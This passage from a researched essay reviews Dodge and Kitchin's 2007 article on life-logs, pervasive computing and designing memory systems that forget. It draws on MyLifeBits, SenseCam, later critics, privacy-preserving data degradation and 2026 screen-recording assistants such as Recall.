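# Martin Dodge and Rob Kitchin on pervasive computing and the ethics of forgetting

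## The 2007 article and the life-logs it examined

*'Outlines of a world coming into existence'* (2007), by Martin Dodge and Rob Kitchin, is about life-logs. They define a life-log as a single digital record of everything a person experiences, which sensors capture automatically and a computer keeps permanently. Nobody had built a complete one when they wrote, though several laboratories had working parts. Dodge and Kitchin asked what living with a complete life-log would be like. They worried that people would come to police themselves by their own records, and they proposed that designers build life-logs that forget.

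Both authors are geographers, Dodge at the University of Manchester and Kitchin at Maynooth in Ireland. They had already written two books together on the geography of the internet. In the early 2000s, as Kitchin recalls in *Rob Kitchin MRIA*, they turned to software and how it shapes places such as airports, supermarkets and homes. This background helps to explain why they wrote so much about location in an article on memory, where they imagined a life-log that would hold every route its owner had ever taken.

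*The ethics of forgetting in an age of pervasive computing* first appeared in March 2005 as Working Paper 92 of University College London's Centre for Advanced Spatial Analysis, where Dodge then worked. Dodge and Kitchin revised it in July 2006, and the journal *Environment and Planning B* published it in 2007 under a new title (volume 34, number 3, pages 431–445). The new title adapts a phrase from another geographer, Nigel Thrift, who had written of trying to capture "the outlines of a world just coming into existence".

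The revision made the article more cautious. In 2005 Dodge and Kitchin wrote flatly that a life-log "will provide" a record of every action and conversation, but in 2007 they attributed that aim to the developers. They also added a paragraph describing their project as "an imaginative geography of the future", one that might never come about. The article is best read as they describe it, since they relied on prototypes, conference papers, press reports and artworks and did not study people living with life-logs.

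### Pervasive computing and the third way of recording the past

Pervasive computing means putting computing power into everyday objects and places so that people stop noticing it. Dodge and Kitchin took their definition from Anne Galloway, a writer on computing and cities, and their examples include cars, phones, fridges and fitness equipment. Such objects can keep a record of when and where someone switched them on, for how long, and what the person did with them.

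A life-log would gather all of those histories into one archive. It would also copy every e-mail, song and television programme that reached its owner. Wearable devices would record sights and sounds continuously, and other sensors would record things the owner never consciously noticed, such as heart rate, blood pressure and air pollution. Each record would include the time and the location, potentially accurate to a few millimetres, and the owner could search the whole archive. The life-log would record indiscriminately, unlike a diary, whose writer chooses what seems worth including.

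Dodge and Kitchin gauge the importance of life-logs by citing Geoffrey Bowker, a scholar of information systems, who had remarked that new ways of recording the past are rare. They report his view that only two, writing and the printing press, have appeared in the last millennium, and add that life-logs "are set to become the third". The dating can't be right, since writing is some five thousand years old. Bowker's own list also seems to have been different. The Center for Advanced Study's notice for *The Past and the Internet*, a lecture he gave in Urbana, Illinois, under the same title as the essay they cite, gives the period as "several millennia" and lists the internet third. So the prediction that life-logs will be the third is Dodge and Kitchin's own. Little in their later argument depends on it, because a life-log could be harmful without being as important as print.

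### The machines they had in view

All these projects descend from the Memex, a machine that Vannevar Bush described in 1945 but nobody built. Bush, who directed the US government's wartime scientific research office, imagined a desk in which a person would keep all their books, records and letters on microfilm. The user would link items into trails, following the way one thought suggests another. Bush also imagined a walnut-sized camera, worn on the forehead, for photographing anything worth keeping. Dodge and Kitchin saw the life-log as doing everything the Memex would do and more. Bush's user still had to take each photograph, whereas a life-log would record automatically.

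Dodge and Kitchin thought Microsoft's MyLifeBits was probably the most comprehensive life-logging project under way. Its test subject was Gordon Bell, a computer engineer and Microsoft researcher. The team set out to digitise his papers, photographs and correspondence, along with everything that followed. In *The MyLifeBits Lifetime Store* (2003), Gemmell, Lueder and Bell said that a complete digital record of a life had become affordable. In *Challenges in using lifetime personal information stores* (2004), Bell, Gemmell and Lueder predicted that within five years a personal computer would be able to hold everything its owner read, wrote and heard, and many of the images they saw.

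Gemmell, Bell and Lueder gave a fuller account in *MyLifeBits* (January 2006). They called Memex their blueprint and described a database that captured every web page Bell visited, every telephone call and chat session, and all mouse and keyboard activity. By November 2005 it held about 245,000 items, including some 97,000 e-mails and 71,000 web pages. The archive took up roughly 108 gigabytes, with 1,303 videos accounting for more than half.

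At the time, storage limited how much of "everything" a life-log could keep. The team estimated that a terabyte, about a thousand gigabytes, would last an 80-year life at a little over one gigabyte a month. Bell's collection, excluding video, was growing at half that rate, so a lifetime of documents would fit on a disk they expected to be on sale by 2008. A lifetime of continuous video would be too large. When the researchers briefly tried recording television programmes that somebody might want to watch, they soon had nearly two terabytes.

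The collection was useful because its records were linked. Suppose Bell wanted a document and remembered only that he had looked at it on a trip to Boston. He could find the trip in his GPS trail and pull up everything the system had logged that day, including the document. Each extra stream of records gives the searcher another way to find things, which is why Gemmell and colleagues wrote that they never regretted capturing something and often regretted not capturing more.

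Pictures came from SenseCam, a small camera worn round the neck. According to Microsoft Research, Lyndsay Williams began the first prototype in 2003 with the idea of a "black box" accident recorder for people. In *SenseCam*, Hodges, Williams and colleagues (2006) described a later version, which had no viewfinder and a wide-angle lens that took in nearly everything in front of the wearer. It took a photograph when light, temperature or noise changed markedly, when something moved in front of the camera while the wearer was still, or when about 30 seconds had passed without a trigger. The designers chose this over shooting continuously and sorting the images later, partly to save power and memory, and partly because they thought continuous capture was more likely to worry people about privacy.

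Sunil Vemuri at the MIT Media Lab focused on sound. His system, "what was I thinking", archived all of a person's conversations and let the user search the transcripts. Nokia planned a commercial software product, Lifeblog, which would arrange a phone's photographs and interactions along a timeline.

### What the developers promised

The promised benefits of a life-log included replacing photo albums, notepads and shelves of CDs, helping people find their belongings, and letting them track their diet, fitness and stress over years. Gemmell told New Scientist that MyLifeBits addressed the "giant shoebox problem", the difficulty of finding one photograph among thousands. The MyLifeBits team compared having a "surrogate memory" to having an assistant who never forgot anything, and called the feeling freeing and secure. But when a disk failure destroyed four months of one researcher's saved web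 pages, the team described the loss as "a severe emotional blow", perhaps like losing one's own memories.

The most serious promise of life-logging was to help people with failing memories, and there is some clinical evidence for it. Hodges and colleagues reported a 12-month trial with one patient with amnesia, which Microsoft Research's *Using SenseCam to Alleviate Memory Loss* describes. Mrs B, aged 63, had lost much of her memory to a brain infection, and without aids she typically forgot an event completely within five days. She wore the SenseCam camera at events she wanted to remember, then spent about an hour reviewing the pictures every two days for two weeks. By the end, she could recall around 80 percent of an event, and she seemed to keep the memory after she stopped looking at the pictures.

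The result comes from one patient, but the effect was large. Hodges and colleagues published it in September 2006, two months after Dodge and Kitchin had finished revising their article, which was too late for them to include it. Dodge and Kitchin listed help for "frail memories" among the attractions of life-logging and acknowledged that dementia is traumatic, but they never worked through a case like Mrs B's, in which a person already forgets far too much.

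### Artists who logged themselves

Dodge and Kitchin complained that many technologists strategically avoided the awkward questions about life-logs. The complaint has some merit, although Gemmell and colleagues did acknowledge the legal and social questions, which they placed outside the scope of their research, and referred readers to another article. The two geographers turned to artists who had thought about what a logged life would be like.

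Alberto Frigo was photographing every object he used with his right hand, each time he used it, to make an autobiography. An artist known as Stephanie recorded everything she bought in 2001 and put the list online with descriptions, photographs, times, places and prices. Not counting a new home, she bought 2,586 goods and services, about seven a day, for a total of $73,549.14. Ellie Harrison photographed everything she ate for a year.

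Dodge and Kitchin read Frigo's project as a question about our everyday dependence on technology, and Stephanie's as a criticism of consumer excess. Both records are exact enough to show something the person would ordinarily overlook. The logs were partial, though, the artists chose what to record, and Frigo made his by hand. They give some idea of what it is like to see one's habits listed in full, but they can't show how people would behave if the recording were automatic and covered everything.

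### Capta, surveillance and sousveillance

Stephanie's list includes prices but not her reasons for wanting the things. Dodge and Kitchin called records of this sort "capta", from the Latin for "to take", whereas "data" comes from the Latin for "to give". They used "data" for everything that someone could record about the world and "capta" for the part that someone has selected and taken. They borrowed the distinction from a writer named Jensen, who thought it an unfortunate accident that science had settled on the word "datum", because scientists take what suits their purpose from nature rather than simply being given it.

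If every record is a selection, then so is a life-log, however many sensors feed it. That fits a little awkwardly with the idea of a total record. Curry (2007), in *Being there then*, reports a common joke that MyLifeBits should have been called "BitsOfMyLife". Curry, also a geographer, gives examples of what the system left out. Illness, sex, sleep and dreams are the more convincing ones. Curry also says that it did not log keystrokes, but this looks mistaken, since its makers say that it recorded all keyboard activity.

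Most capta about a person in 2007 came from outside sources, and the article gives many everyday examples. London's Oyster card made Underground passengers identifiable and let the operator follow their journeys. Cameras for the city's congestion charge read the number plate of every vehicle entering or leaving the centre. Shops used loyalty cards to link purchases to named customers and predict what they would buy next. Dodge and Kitchin called the trail of these records a person's "capta shadow". Organisations were increasingly combining the records and using them to make automatic decisions, such as blocking a bank card when a purchase doesn't fit the owner's usual pattern of places, times and amounts.

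Dodge and Kitchin classed all of this as surveillance, because an outside organisation does the recording and controls the record. With a life-log, the individual's own devices would do the recording, and the individual would hold the archive. They compared surveillance to biography and life-logging to autobiography. They admitted that the line was blurred in practice, because outsiders still controlled many of the devices that might one day feed a life-log.

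Dodge and Kitchin called this recording from the inside "sousveillance", a word that can have a different meaning elsewhere. In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) formed it from the French for "below" and "to watch" to describe people using the tools of surveillance to observe those in authority. Their best-known example is George Holliday, the Los Angeles resident who videotaped police officers beating Rodney King. They also staged performances in shops, where people with wearable cameras filmed in front of the stores' security staff.

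Steve Mann's idea of sousveillance also covers personal recording, so Dodge and Kitchin were not misusing the term, but they kept only that part of its meaning. In their 2005 version they used the word without citing Mann, and in 2007 they cited Mann and colleagues while describing sousveillance as individuals watching themselves. This narrower meaning matters for the rest of their argument. Holliday's tape recorded the police and made powerful people answerable, whereas a life-log mostly records its owner and exposes them if somebody else gets hold of it.

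### Thin and thick memory

Dodge and Kitchin distinguished between thin and thick memory. Thin memory is the factual record of an event, which a machine can store as text, numbers, sound or pictures. Thick memory is remembrance with its emotion, context and meaning, and it gives people their sense of who they are. In their example, a life-log stores a view of a place as ones and zeros that encode intensities of colour, perhaps with a date and location attached. Anyone who opens the file sees a picture, which also reminds the owner of the day.

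In the 2007 version, Dodge and Kitchin added a sentence denying that thick memory is just many strands of thin memory tied together. They seem to have anticipated the objection that the thin records might eventually thicken if one added the conversation, the weather, the heart rate and the e-mails from that evening and linked them all, as MyLifeBits did. They asserted the point more than they argued for it. The meaning of an event, they wrote, is missing from the log because it is "not collectable".

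Curry supplies an argument that Dodge and Kitchin lacked, taken from the philosopher Arthur Danto. Danto imagines a perfect witness who knows everything that happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down as it happens. In July 1946 this witness could have recorded the birth of George W. Bush, but not that the forty-third president of the United States was born that day, because the fact that made the birth historic did not exist yet. Much of what a day means to someone also depends on later events, which make it the day of the last visit or of the first meeting with a future husband. No number of sensors could have recorded that meaning at the time.

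In Curry's view, playing back a life-log gives people mnemonics, fragments that remind them of what they have partly forgotten. Mrs B's pictures fit this description fairly well. They brought back events she could not otherwise remember, and she still remembered them after she stopped using the pictures. A stranger looking through the same files would have no memories for the pictures to bring back.

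## How a complete personal record could become a means of control

A stranger who opens someone's life-log can learn where the owner was, when, and with whom, even without the owner's memories. That may be enough for an insurer or a police officer. Dodge and Kitchin based their main warning on this. Their argument is spread across the article and has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Life-logs will be nearly complete. They will record continuously and attach a place to everything.
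2. Other people will gain access to them, including courts, police, insurers, employers and marketers.
3. People who expect others to be able to retrieve anything they do will discipline themselves.

If all three hold, the patchy surveillance that organisations already carry out turns into a panopticon that each person carries around.

### From oligopticon to panopticon

The panopticon was a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a central tower, from which a guard can see into any cell without being seen. Since the inmates never know whether the guard is looking, or even whether the tower is occupied, the safe course is to behave as if they are always being watched.

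An oligopticon is a form of surveillance that covers some places and times well and others not at all. Dodge and Kitchin thought surveillance in cities was still like this, for reasons they took from *Cities* (2002), by the geographers Ash Amin and Nigel Thrift. The networks of control don't fit together. They can't reach everywhere, so they can't capture everything that happens, and people will keep inventing new places and times that the networks miss. The operator of the Oyster card could track a passenger to a station exit, and a supermarket could list what she bought, but neither had a record of the walk in between.

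A life-log would record a person's walk too, because the sensors would go wherever she went. It would also put her journey and her shopping in one archive. Dodge and Kitchin called the result a "mobile panopticon". They admitted that in 2007 most devices recorded only while someone was using them, and that nobody was merging all the data streams.

Dodge and Kitchin expected a life-log to exert control by exposing indiscretions and minor offences that nobody would otherwise notice. If penalties followed, people would become more careful, and society would end up "ultraconservative". Linking many people's logs would make this worse. They presented all this as a possible extreme, and it is fairest to judge it as one.

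A guard in Bentham's prison has to be watching when an inmate breaks a rule, or the inmate gets away with it. A permanent life-log removes that limit, because somebody could look up what its owner did twenty years earlier, when the rules may have been different.

### The questions Dodge and Kitchin left open

Dodge and Kitchin assumed that the owner would hold the life-log, but they didn't know who else might have a right to it. Partners, friends and colleagues would appear in it and might claim access. Police might seize it for a court case, and it was unclear whether they would get the whole archive or only certain dates. Nobody had settled who would control a child's log or inherit a dead person's. Dodge and Kitchin also asked whether keeping a life-log would stay voluntary, or whether governments and businesses would push people into it.

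Dodge and Kitchin asked whether a court should believe a person's account or their life-log when the two conflict. They also asked whether someone could plant a false record, or steal a life-log as thieves steal passports. They did not try to solve these problems.

The panopticon argument depends most on whether the owner can switch the log off. Bentham's inmates have no control over the tower, so a life-log with a working pause button would be much less like a prison. But Dodge and Kitchin wondered whether a court would treat a pause or a deletion as a sign of guilt, and whether the log would record the deletion itself. If so, people would be afraid to use the pause button. Jacquemard, Novitzky and colleagues point out in *Challenges and Opportunities of Lifelog Technologies* that the first designs of both SenseCam and Memoto, a tiny wearable camera, had no way to pause or stop.

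Dodge and Kitchin also called the log "an exact record of what the sensor 'saw'", free from bias, which seems to conflict with their word "capta". But a record can be both exact and selective, as when a camera accurately shows what was in front of it and misses everything behind it. People go wrong when they treat an accurate selection as complete. A GPS trail, for example, shows where the device went, but somebody else may have been carrying it.

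Dodge and Kitchin seem to have been aware of this, because they described the record as "seemingly objective" when they made the panopticon argument. The argument depends only on the record seeming objective. A log with gaps could even be more dangerous to its owner than a complete one, if the missing part would have cleared them.

### How complete would a life-log be?

The fullest early reply came from three computer scientists at the University of Southampton. O'Hara, Tuffield and Shadbolt, in *Lifelogging* (2009), dismissed the article's remedy of built-in error as unrealistic, but their more useful criticism was of the way people were imagining life-logs in the first place. They thought that the debate rested on four doubtful assumptions:

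- the logs will consist of personal information;
- they will cover everything;
- they will include things that people have traditionally kept private;
- keeping one will become normal, perhaps through social pressure.

O'Hara and colleagues said that the case against life-logging would suffer if any one of these four assumptions were false, and that all four might be. That claim seems too strong for the panopticon argument. They doubted the assumptions about personal and private information because they expected people to publish much of what they logged, as people were already doing on Facebook and Flickr. But sharing logs freely makes outside access easier, since an insurer doesn't need a court order to read what a customer has posted online.

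Their doubt about coverage is a stronger objection. Gordon Bell and Steve Mann recorded nearly everything because they had unusual resources and believed in the idea. O'Hara and colleagues expected ordinary people to buy a gadget, use it until the novelty wore off, and sometimes leave the GPS at home. The resulting log would be detailed in some places and empty in others, which seems much like an oligopticon. Gaps alone don't defeat the argument, since Bentham's guard doesn't have to watch all the time either. But people can relax if they know where the gaps are, as someone who deliberately left the GPS in a drawer does.

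Research on how people used such records also suggested that few would want a complete one. By 2010 hardly anyone apart from Bell and Mann had tried to capture everything. SenseCam pictures helped people recall everyday events, but in one test the benefit fell sharply within three months. When Petrelli and Whittaker asked people with large digital collections to pick the objects at home that held memories for them, fewer than 2 percent of the choices were digital.

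This is good evidence that people wouldn't go to much trouble to keep a total record, but weaker evidence that such a record would be harmless. Somebody else could still search an archive that its owner never opens, and if recording becomes effortless, it may continue whether or not the owner finds it useful.

In a later review, Jacquemard and colleagues used Dodge and Kitchin's definition of a life-log but left out the parts about recording all of a person's experiences and storing them permanently.

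### Who else would read it?

Critics such as O'Hara and colleagues thought many of the privacy fears were overblown, but they largely agreed with Dodge and Kitchin about access to life-logs. They accepted that the authorities could seize any life-log they knew about, and added that governments are not known for restraint in such matters.

Governments had already shown an interest in such records. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a project called LifeLog that would have gathered a person's transactions, calls and movements into a timeline. It cancelled the project in 2004 under pressure from civil libertarians, then started another that year to equip soldiers with sensors and produce digital reports from the battlefield. Jacquemard and colleagues observe that the whole purpose of a soldier's log is to give other people access to it.

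A person may also feel pressured to hand over the record even when no one requires it. The US authorities wrongly suspected Hasan Elahi, an art professor at Rutgers University, of terrorism in 2002. He began logging his life and posting it online as an alibi in advance. O'Hara and colleagues saw this as empowering, because he would have his own evidence if the FBI came back. Jacquemard and colleagues saw a suspect taking on the burden of proving his innocence. Both descriptions seem right, but the second is more worrying if most people start keeping logs, because a person without one may then look as though they have something to hide.

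Jacquemard and colleagues reviewed 52 works on the ethics of life-logging, which they collected in April 2013. Privacy came up in 26 of them, more than any other concern, and 13 discussed the harm of impeding forgetting. Most of the discussion was about people logging their own lives. The reviewers thought far too little attention was paid to logs held by companies and governments, which could compile a log of someone who had never chosen to keep one.

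Their search method may explain part of this neglect. They looked for terms such as "lifelog" and "SenseCam" together with "ethic", "moral" or "normative", and deliberately left out "privacy" and "surveillance". Somebody writing about supermarket records or police databases might never use the word "lifelog". Still, the point about companies exposes a weakness in the argument of Dodge and Kitchin, who start with a record held by its owner and then ask how others might get it. A company may hold the record from the start.

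### Would people police themselves?

Dodge and Kitchin offered the least support for the premise about self-discipline. They gave no example of anyone who had behaved differently because of a life-log. Elahi's case comes closest of those here, since he organised part of his life around what an investigator might ask, but he did so after he had been investigated.

Constant watching evidently didn't make Jennifer Ringley more guarded. From 1996 to 2003 she broadcast images from a webcam in her home to anyone on the internet. At first she filtered out private moments, but for most of those years she didn't. She had chosen to be watched, though, and her viewers couldn't raise her insurance premium or dismiss her from a job.

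People plausibly behave differently when they expect to be recorded, and those who disagree about life-logs often take this for granted. O'Hara and colleagues, who argued that life-logs would add little to existing surveillance, remarked that anyone in public might already end up on some record and would be wise to behave accordingly. Dodge and Kitchin worried about this same habit. Jacquemard and colleagues found four works that listed changes in behaviour among the benefits of life-logging, partly because criminals might hesitate if they expected a record. The same expectation could also discourage someone from going to a protest. None of these writers had measured how strong the effect would be.

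### The recorders of 2026

By late 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI both offered software that records what people do on their computers. Microsoft's version, Recall, periodically saves pictures of the screen on certain Windows 11 machines and makes them searchable. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, it stays off until the user turns it on, and it doesn't record sound or continuous video. The pictures are encrypted and stay on the computer, and Microsoft can't view them. Users can pause the recording, exclude apps and websites, and delete any of the pictures. When the pictures fill the space set aside for them, Recall deletes the oldest.

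Microsoft added much of this protection after the first version of Recall drew a backlash. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports that this version left sensitive information in unsecured text files and that the backlash led Microsoft to delay the release. The new protection may also have limits. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* (September 2026) describes a researcher who accessed the rebuilt version's records from an ordinary Windows login, without breaking the encryption. Microsoft replied that Recall was working as designed. According to the same article, under 10 percent of Windows 11 computers can run Recall.

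Recall therefore counts against the prediction of a nearly complete record. It covers one screen on a minority of computers and discards old material. The evidence on access is mixed. Microsoft has denied itself access, which Dodge and Kitchin might not have expected, but anyone who can get into the owner's account or persuade a court to demand the archive can still search it.

OpenAI released Computer History for Mac users of ChatGPT in August 2026. Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* quotes the company's announcement that the feature lets ChatGPT learn from "everything you do on your computer". However, OpenAI explains in its instructions, *Using your computer and browser*, that users choose which apps and websites to include, and that ChatGPT can draw only on the activity it captured. The instructions therefore describe capta rather than the total record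 the announcement suggests.

Computer History logs clicks, typing and switches between apps, but doesn't take screenshots or record sound. It keeps these events on the Mac for up to 48 hours, and OpenAI's servers process them into written "memories", according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*. OpenAI says that it doesn't keep the events afterwards. The memories stay on the Mac as plain text until the user deletes them, but MacStories points out that ChatGPT also sends them to OpenAI with the user's request when they are relevant to a question.

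Dodge and Kitchin expected a machine to keep an exact recording with no interpretation. Computer History instead keeps an interpretation and discards the recording. ChatGPT's meeting notes work similarly, as the software deletes the audio once it has written the notes. The resulting record is less complete and less exact, but it may be more useful to an outsider, who could read a page about somebody's day much faster than they could watch a recording of it. If the summary is wrong, the owner may no longer have the recording that would correct it.

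Neither recorder tracks its owner's movements around town, so the detailed trail of places that Dodge and Kitchin imagined is missing. But the merging of separate data streams, which they said nobody had achieved in 2007, has come closer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for September and October describe connections to a user's e-mail, calendar, health information, bank accounts and credit report. Not all of these are available everywhere, and the user has to connect each one. Someone who connects them all gives a single assistant access to records that a doctor, a bank and an e-mail provider used to hold separately.

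ChatGPT can also remember details from earlier conversations. It stores these memories separately, so, as OpenAI warns, deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories that came from it, and users have to delete those too. A newer option, locked chats, hides conversations behind a PIN but doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps them. Dodge and Kitchin asked whether deleting something from a life-log would erase it or only remove it from view, and ChatGPT users need to know which of the two they are doing.

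Of these products, the connected assistant best supports the premise about access. It makes surveillance harder to distinguish from sousveillance, because people choose to supply the records but a company runs the service that holds their conversations and memories. Recall is much closer to the article's idea of a log that its owner holds.

Microsoft is also testing a less ambitious memory app that saves only what the user selects, according to *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026). By Dodge and Kitchin's definition, the app is closer to a diary than to a life-log.

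So far, people have visibly reacted to these recorders more by avoiding them than by behaving well in front of them. The Windows Central reporter owned several computers that could run Recall but had not used it, even though the pictures would never leave his machine. OpenAI advises people to pause Computer History during sensitive work, and during conversations unless the others have agreed. Because the manufacturer recommends these pauses, it is hard to present one as a sign of guilt.

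That could change if the recorder stopped being optional in practice. On business accounts, an administrator has to allow Computer History, and each worker then decides whether to turn it on. If all of a worker's colleagues had turned it on and their manager had noticed, the worker could feel pressure to do the same, which is much the situation Dodge and Kitchin feared.

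## Why and how a machine should forget

A worker who can't comfortably refuse a recorder would still be better off if the recorder forgot things. Dodge and Kitchin wanted every life-log to be designed to forget. It would lose some records, blur others and alter a few, roughly as a person's memory does, while staying useful to its owner. They preferred this to keeping life-logs perfect and relying on laws or company policies to control their use.

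### What forgetting is good for

Dodge and Kitchin, who said they were playing devil's advocate, argued that forgetting sets people free, whereas the developers of life-logs mostly treated it as a fault to repair. In their view, forgetting lets people live with their conscience, move on from their past and build a new life. It also lets a society settle its differences by debate and negotiation, and because "forgetting allows forgiving", people can still belong to that society after doing something wrong.

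The article discusses these benefits in only a few sentences, and its step from forgetting to forgiving is shaky, because a person has to remember what someone did in order to forgive them. It is more defensible to say that forgiveness lasts better when nothing keeps bringing the offence back. Two friends can get over an insult they both half remember, but it would be harder if either of them could replay a recording of it during their next argument.

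The legal philosopher Anita Allen (2008), in *Dredging Up the Past*, worried that life-logs would lead people to overvalue passing details and would give others material for emotional blackmail. She held that people have a legitimate moral interest in distancing themselves from everyday misfortunes and errors, and that they need to be "safe from memory" to do it. In her example, a woman slaps a friend at a party, a dozen bystanders record it, and the story gets out. Even if the woman deletes the slap from her own life-log and her friend forgives her, she won't be able to forget it.

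O'Hara and colleagues replied that a fuller record would help her. A single photograph shows only the slap, but a life-log could also show the drinking that led to it, the apology, and the years of friendship before and after. In their view, people get over a mistake by seeing that it was out of character, and someone who merely forgets it seems not to have learned anything. Similarly, they argued that a therapist could help people who brood on the past by countering one embarrassing picture of a party with a hundred unembarrassing ones.

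This works if whoever looks at the log is patient and sympathetic. Someone who wants to embarrass the woman will copy the slap and leave out the apology. O'Hara and colleagues describe this happening to Jennifer Ringley, whose webcam was meant to give a realistic picture of a young woman's life. She lost control of the images, and the pornographic ones began to circulate without the rest.

Their point about learning is better, but it mainly concerns timing. The woman may need to remember the slap for some months, but after that she can keep the lesson without the footage, just as people stay careful with hot pans after they have forgotten a particular burn. A record that starts full and fades later would provide both the context O'Hara and colleagues want and the distance Allen wants.

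Some evidence suggests that people benefit from getting rid of records. *Design for forgetting* (2013), a study of what people do with their digital possessions after a breakup, found that the possessions were often upsetting and reported strong evidence for the value of intentional forgetting. But the people in the study chose what to dispose of, whereas Dodge and Kitchin wanted the machine to do it automatically.

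### Six ways to forget a journey

Dodge and Kitchin based their design on *The Seven Sins of Memory* (2001), by the psychologist Daniel Schacter. They used six of the seven memory failures he describes and illustrated them with a journey across a city.

| Failure | In a person | In the record of the journey | Stage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transience | Memories fade with time | Details of the route blur as the record ages | Storage | Removes information |
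| Absentmindedness | Attention was elsewhere | A sensor was off or pointing the wrong way, so part of the trip is missing | Capture | Removes information |
| Blocking | A name is on the tip of the tongue | A search fails now but works at another time | Query | Withholds information temporarily |
| Misattribution | A memory gets attached to the wrong source | A coffee at Caffè Nero goes down as one at Starbucks | Capture | Puts in something false |
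| Suggestibility | Someone else plants a memory | After a time, the route moves to another believable street | Later rewriting | Puts in something false |
| Bias | People unknowingly edit their past | Software rewrites the trip to fit the owner's past habits | Later rewriting | Puts in something false |

Schacter's seventh failure, persistence, appears only in a footnote. It means remembering what one would rather forget, and it is the failure a permanent life-log would make worse.

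The article presents the six forms of forgetting as a set, but its argument for forgetting supports only some of them. Somebody who wants to move on from their past needs old records to fade, but a false record of where they bought coffee doesn't help them move on.

False details do offer a different protection, deniability. If any record might be wrong, an insurer or a police officer can't safely rely on it, even when it happens to be right. Dodge and Kitchin insisted that they were only "tweaking" the past, because the overall journey from A to B would still be correct. But whether a tweak is harmless depends on who uses the record. The owner may not care which of two streets they walked down, but it matters if the police are investigating a burglary on one of them. The software can't predict which details will matter.

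Bias would also work against Dodge and Kitchin's aim of using forgetting to let people become someone new. It would rewrite events to match the owner's past behaviour and preferences. That would conveniently erase a single lapse, such as the slap at the party, but it would erase the first signs of a change too. If a man who had gone to the pub every Friday for ten years stopped going, the software might well record that he was still going.

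### How fast should a location fade?

Dodge and Kitchin wanted details to fade in proportion to the time that had passed, but they gave no formula. A simple one, with numbers invented for illustration, is

r(t) = r₀ + kt

where r is the error in a recorded location, t is the age of the record in days, r₀ is the error at the start and k is the error added each day. Suppose that the sensor is accurate to 5 metres and the log adds 10 metres a day. After 30 days the error is 5 + 10 × 30 = 305 metres, so the record still shows which neighbourhood the owner was in but not which café. After a year it is 3,655 metres, which in a large city narrows things down to a few districts.

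It matters a great deal where the software applies the blur. The easiest method would be to keep the exact location and add a random error whenever someone searches for it. Suppose that the typical error is 300 metres, that it is equally likely to fall in any direction, and that the software draws a new one for each search. Somebody could then ask the same question 100 times and average the answers. Independent errors partly cancel out, and the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers:

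300 ÷ √100 = 30 metres

That is enough to identify a short stretch of street. To prevent this, the log has to degrade the stored location itself and destroy the original.

Even permanently blurring each location in the log is not quite enough, because people keep going back to the same places. If the owner sleeps at home for 100 nights and the log blurs each night's location separately by a random 300 metres, averaging the 100 records gives the home to within about 30 metres. A safer method is to replace each location with the name of a larger area that contains it. Every night at home then produces the same record, so averaging reveals nothing more.

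### Databases that let records decay

Computer scientists were developing this safer method at about the same time, although they started from privacy law rather than human memory. Van Heerde, Anciaux and colleagues (2007), in *Exploring personalized life cycle policies*, described a database that makes records less exact in steps. In their example, it keeps a person's coordinates for ten minutes, then only the building, and after a week only the city. After a year it deletes the location. *Data degradation*, a paper on the same approach, assumes that a less accurate version of the data is often enough for long-term uses.

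Ordinary databases are badly suited to forgetting, since deleting a record doesn't guarantee that it disappears from the disk. If all records fade on the same schedule, those that arrived together are due to fade together, so the system can process them in batches. It can also work out the building and the city when a location first arrives and store each version separately. To make the record less exact, it then only has to delete the most exact version left. Storing the extra versions takes more space and makes adding records slower.

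Van Heerde and colleagues wanted people to choose their own schedules, but found that those choices could help identify them. They generated random test data for five users whose names disappeared from their records after 5 to 14 minutes. A database snapshot taken at 21:03:33 included a record from 20:54:56 that had already lost its name. Three of the users had chosen 11 or 14 minutes, so their names would still have been there. An attacker who knew everyone's schedule could therefore rule those three out, raising the chance of guessing the right person from one in five to one in two.

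The report left the speed tests for later. According to *Protecting privacy*, a news item about van Heerde's doctoral thesis, his further work on storage and indexing showed that the approach was realistic. The approach covers only transience, one of the article's six kinds of forgetting. A record reduced from a street in Versailles to "Versailles" is less precise but still true.

The recorders of 2026 also discard things, mostly for other reasons. Disk space limits how much Recall keeps, so an owner who sets aside more of it keeps more of their past. ChatGPT's Computer History keeps written summaries, which are fairly close to the "impression of the route" that Dodge and Kitchin wanted instead of a perfect recording. But the summaries don't fade with age, and their purpose is to make ChatGPT more helpful.

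O'Hara and colleagues proposed a gentler approach for life-logs, ranking items by how often the owner used them so that neglected ones would sink in search results. This would make searching easier and might spare the owner some unwelcome reminders, but it would do little for privacy, because anyone determined could keep scrolling.

### An alibi, a failing memory and a friend's log

Hasan Elahi, who logged his life as an alibi, needed a record that other people would believe. O'Hara and colleagues explain that a log can be convincing because its parts support one another, as when photographs match a GPS trail and the trail matches a calendar. If his recorded locations became 10 metres less precise each day, a year-old record would still show which city he had been in, but not whether he had entered a particular building.

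Built-in errors would do far more damage to his alibi. A prosecutor could point out that the software was designed to make up believable details, which would cast doubt even on records it had never altered. The deniability that protects guilty owners would therefore also stop innocent ones from using their records as a defence. Elahi could exempt certain days from alteration, but innocent people seldom know in advance which day they will have to account for.

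Dementia is an even harder case. In *Remembering through lifelogging*, Harvey, Langheinrich and Ward observe that human memory is often unreliable and survey ways of supporting it. A machine that copied memory's failures would be of little use to someone whose own memory was already failing. False details would be especially cruel. A healthy owner who reads "Starbucks" may remember that it was really Caffè Nero, but a person with severe memory loss has nothing to check the record against. It is odd that Dodge and Kitchin proposed having the software plant false memories, since they themselves asked what harm such memories might do to a life-log's owner.

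Slow fading might be acceptable, because Mrs B seemed to keep her memories after she stopped looking at her SenseCam pictures. A log that kept everything in full detail for a few months might have served her nearly as well as a permanent one. Other patients may need their records for life, so the owner or a carer would need to be able to slow the fading or turn it off. But an employer or insurer could then ask healthy people to use that setting too.

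A friend who came along on the journey may have a log that stays exact. If the owner's log has only faded, the friend's log fills in what is missing, and the owner loses only some privacy. If the owner's log now places the walk on another street, the two logs conflict. Anyone comparing them will trust the friend's and may suspect the owner of tampering.

### Would anyone choose a forgetful machine?

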